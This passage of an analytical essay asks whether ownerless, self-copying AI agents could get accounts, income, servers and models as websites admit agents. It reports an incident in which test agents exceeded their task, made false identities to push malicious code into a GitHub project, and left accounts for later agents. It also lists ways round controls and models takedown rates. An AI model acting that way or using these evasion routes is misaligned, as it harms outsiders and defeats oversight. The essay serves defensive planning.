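AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that by that summer two models succeeded more than 60% of the time across 11 of the 20 kinds of RepliBench task. The best model of early 2023 had managed less than 5%. The 60% figure covers many tasks besides the identity check, and all of them are simpler than their real-world equivalents, so it doesn't show that either model could open a bank account. If KYC does weaken, better fake photographs are more likely to be the cause than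 banks admitting customers' agents, and a bank that bans agents would face the same fakes.

### Could companies stop it from renting a computer?

An ownerless agent needs a server to run its software and a language model to choose its actions. People have argued for years about whether companies and governments could keep it from getting them.

An early post by Segerie (2024), *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, treats an agent's ability to pay for rented processors as one of the main variables. If a processor costs $1 an hour and an agent can continuously earn that much, the agent can keep running and pay for copies of itself, so the number of agents might grow exponentially before levelling off. Segerie thinks removing them all would cost too much, because a single surviving copy could spread again.

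A commenter on the post replied that such agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade the people trying to shut them down. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police.

Other participants in the debate disagreed about whether agents could keep renting computing power. Some thought that an agent's payments for it would be fairly easy to stop, even if its crimes weren't, and that agents would become easier to detect the more they did. Their opponents answered that many companies rent out powerful machines with minimal KYC, that an agent could recruit people to buy hardware or set up fake companies, and that some countries might keep lax rules to attract AI businesses. But they accepted that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of its processors.

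The two sides were partly arguing about different amounts of computing power. Restrictions might well keep rogue agents out of large data centres, but a single agent needs much less computing power. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum post, considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free agent program. According to the post, everything that distinguishes one such agent from another fits in about 50 kilobytes of text files. The agent rents its language model from a vendor, so it can copy the files to a cheap or free server and start a second agent there. Limits on renting advanced processors wouldn't affect such an agent.

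The agent then depends on the vendor, which can close its account. The agent could move to another vendor or to an open-weight model, but if it ran that model itself it would need powerful processors again. Qu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in any agent that can cover its own costs but can't yet copy itself. Such an agent still depends on one host or on an account tied to a person's identity, so whoever controls that host or account can stop it however much money it has.

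A shop that admits customers' agents barely makes it easier for an ownerless agent to operate. Cloud companies' policies matter more, such as Cloudflare's decision to offer temporary accounts without a human sign-up.

| What the agent needs | What stood in the way before | Does admitting delegated agents weaken it? | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address and phone number | Bot tests and phone checks | Yes, some providers now serve agents directly | Sending limits, and websites that refuse the address |
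| Income | Unreliable work, and platforms that pay only into bank accounts | Hardly, because websites mostly admit agents as buyers | Earning more than the agent costs to run |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Nothing, if the agent created the wallet itself | The wallet was already available, but it can now buy more | Getting money into it |
| Bank account or card | KYC | No | KYC, though better fake documents may weaken it |
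| Server | Sign-up checks and a means of payment | Somewhat, where hosts drop the human sign-up step | The host can shut the server down |
| Language model | An account with a vendor, or powerful processors | Slightly, where vendors sell to any wallet | The vendor can close the account, and processors cost money |

The third premise, that an ownerless agent can pass the relaxed test, therefore holds for some mailboxes and for sellers that accept any wallet, but not for banks. The fourth premise, that the old block on automation mattered, is doubtful, because lack of income and identity would hold such an agent back more than a bot test would.

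### Why it might get easier

Software no longer looks suspicious in itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an ownerless agent on a rented server would look like any other web app that uses a language model. A server that called a language model all night might have attracted attention when few such apps existed.

This is a fair point about hosting companies, but AI software is now so common that they would see many such servers even if every shop banned agents. Websites have more choice, because they can exempt signed agents and stay suspicious of other automation. Qu and colleagues want services to keep checks for humans in sensitive places, such as CAPTCHAs or a person's approval. CAPTCHAs seem a poor choice. A person's approval is more useful, particularly if the service already knows the person and can contact her separately from the agent.

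False alarms from customers' agents also make abusive accounts more expensive to find. If a mailbox company spends $5 on staff time to review each suspicious account, and 50 of the 100 accounts it reviews each month turn out to be abusive, it spends $10 for each abusive account it finds. If customers' agents then cause another 950 false alarms a month, the cost rises to $105. The company might reasonably decide to investigate only accounts that do serious damage. An ownerless agent that quietly pays for its server could then go unnoticed for a long time.

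The company could avoid many of these reviews by asking a person to confirm before it unlocks the riskier features, as AgentMail does. This would deter some customers, so the argument is more persuasive for free services that want as many sign-ups as possible.

The agent could also get in by imitating Muse, if a shop exempts Muse's pattern of behaviour. If the shop requires a signature instead, the agent could rent a hosted browser that signs for it. At 50 cents a session, the blogging agent's spare $32 a week would buy 64 sessions, or about nine a day. That might be enough to look after a few accounts, but it would leave no money for a server.

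The best argument that it does is that some companies treat agents as customers and will sell to one with no person behind it. Such an agent can now pay openly, whereas before it might have had to steal an account or persuade someone to buy the service for it. This helps only an agent that has money, though, and a seller can start asking for identification if abuse becomes costly.

### Why little might change

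Human fraudsters already get through these controls, so a sceptic could say that relaxing the bot test gives away very little.

Human fraud shows that account controls can be beaten, but not that an ownerless agent could beat them as easily. When a fraudster's software gets stuck, the fraudster can take over, for example by holding a document up to a camera. An ownerless agent has nobody to do this, so the same control might stop it and let the fraudster through. However, the risk of prison presumably deters some fraudsters, and an ownerless agent has no such reason to stop.

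The sceptic's argument is stronger for KYC, which never relied on detecting automation. A bank that lets existing customers' agents check balances can still ask every new customer for the same identity documents, so admitting those agents doesn't give an ownerless agent a new way to open an account.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks protect banks well, but much of the web doesn't use them. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it with sellers that accept any wallet may never need a bank.

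Theft was also possible before websites admitted agents. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March 2026. They used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in model credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. At $1 an hour, that would run one agent for about 68 years. METR attributed the theft to outside attackers, not AI agents, but a rogue agent with a stolen key could use up a vendor's credits in the same way.

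An agent could also pay people to do what it can't. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical tasks. Someone hired this way could in principle collect a parcel or open an account in their own name.

Both methods give somebody a reason to complain. The owner of a stolen key will probably notice the missing credits, and a helper can keep the money or go to the police. If the agent buys what it needs from companies that welcome agents, and pays on time, nobody has an obvious reason to report it. An agent-friendly web might therefore help an ownerless agent stay online longer, even if it doesn't make getting online much easier.

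If nearly all customers' agents carried signatures and mandates, an agent without them could stand out more than it does today. This is still some way off on ordinary websites, because Muse browses without a signature.

The sceptics have the better case for now, mainly because the agent's biggest problem is income. Their case would weaken if agents became good at earning money online, because sellers that accept any wallet would then be much more useful to ownerless agents.

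### What AISI's agents did on the open internet

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence of how agents cope with the web's existing controls. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a hacking test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

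In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they weren't independent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent created several false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

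This supports the sceptics in one respect, because whatever controls GitHub had at sign-up didn't keep these agents out. The agents had no permission from AISI to act against outsiders, and GitHub confirmed that some of what they did broke its terms. They still operated there under false identities. One agent left accounts behind with instructions, and later agents found and used them. However, a free GitHub account is much easier to get than a bank account.

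The incident provides little evidence about whether an agent could survive without an owner. AISI supplied the computers and paid for the models, so the agents never had to earn money or rent a server. They were trying to complete a task AISI had set, and none tried to break out of its test environment. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also ran on models that OpenAI supplied.

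The conditions were also unusual, because the public can't get these models with the filters off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and was resuming most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

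AISI's earlier tests are better evidence about whether an agent could keep itself running. In 2025, the best models did fairly well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, but worse at copying themselves to new machines and keeping access to them. So an agent that can open an account may still be unable to keep itself running.

### One agent and a thousand agents

If agents can copy themselves, companies would have to remove them faster than new ones appeared, not just keep a single agent out. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a population of such agents to persist as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that the rate of new copies exceeds the rate of shutdowns.

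A small change in the shutdown rate can then have a large effect. Suppose there are 1,000 ownerless agents and 5% of them copy themselves each day. If companies shut down 6% a day, the population shrinks by about 1% a day, and about 25 agents remain after a year. If companies shut down only 4% a day because they worry more about cutting off customers, the population grows by about 1% a day and reaches nearly 38,000 after a year. The same change raises the average life of an agent from about 17 days to 25.

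These rates are invented, and the agents would probably run short of income long before there were 38,000 of them. But the example shows how an agent-friendly web could barely change one agent's prospects and still make a population of agents much harder to control.

*Personality Self-Replicators* considers several ways to remove ownerless agents: hosts could shut down their servers, model vendors could refuse service, payment companies could block funds, and defenders could exploit flaws in the agents' own software. A host or vendor that acts too broadly will also cut off customers' agents, and telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very challenging, according to the post.

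Removal can also fail because some targets survive. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a malicious program that infected computers around the world. It was spreading again within a year. Agents that copy themselves might recover the same way, and the survivors would tend to be the ones best at avoiding shutdown.

On the other hand, many agents now depend on the same few companies. If most of a rogue population of agents rented hosted browsers or paid through Coinbase's facilitator, one company could disrupt a large part of it at once. A population would also attract more attention than a single agent. The commenter who replied to Segerie made this point about money, but it also applies to other activity, such as 38,000 agents opening accounts.

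Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies or governments would affect how common self-funding agents are, but not whether they exist. They don't find this reassuring, because a few agents that are hard to shut down could still do disproportionate harm. Still, limiting their number is important, because a hundred thousand agents sending spam could overwhelm the services that have to remove them, while a hundred would be a nuisance.

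Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sustaining agent exists yet. Companies therefore have time to prepare. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that, before such agents spread, hosts plan how they would find servers that constantly call language models, and that payment companies decide when an agent's activity should trigger stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A host that waits until thousands of its customers run agents will have to rule out many more legitimate servers.
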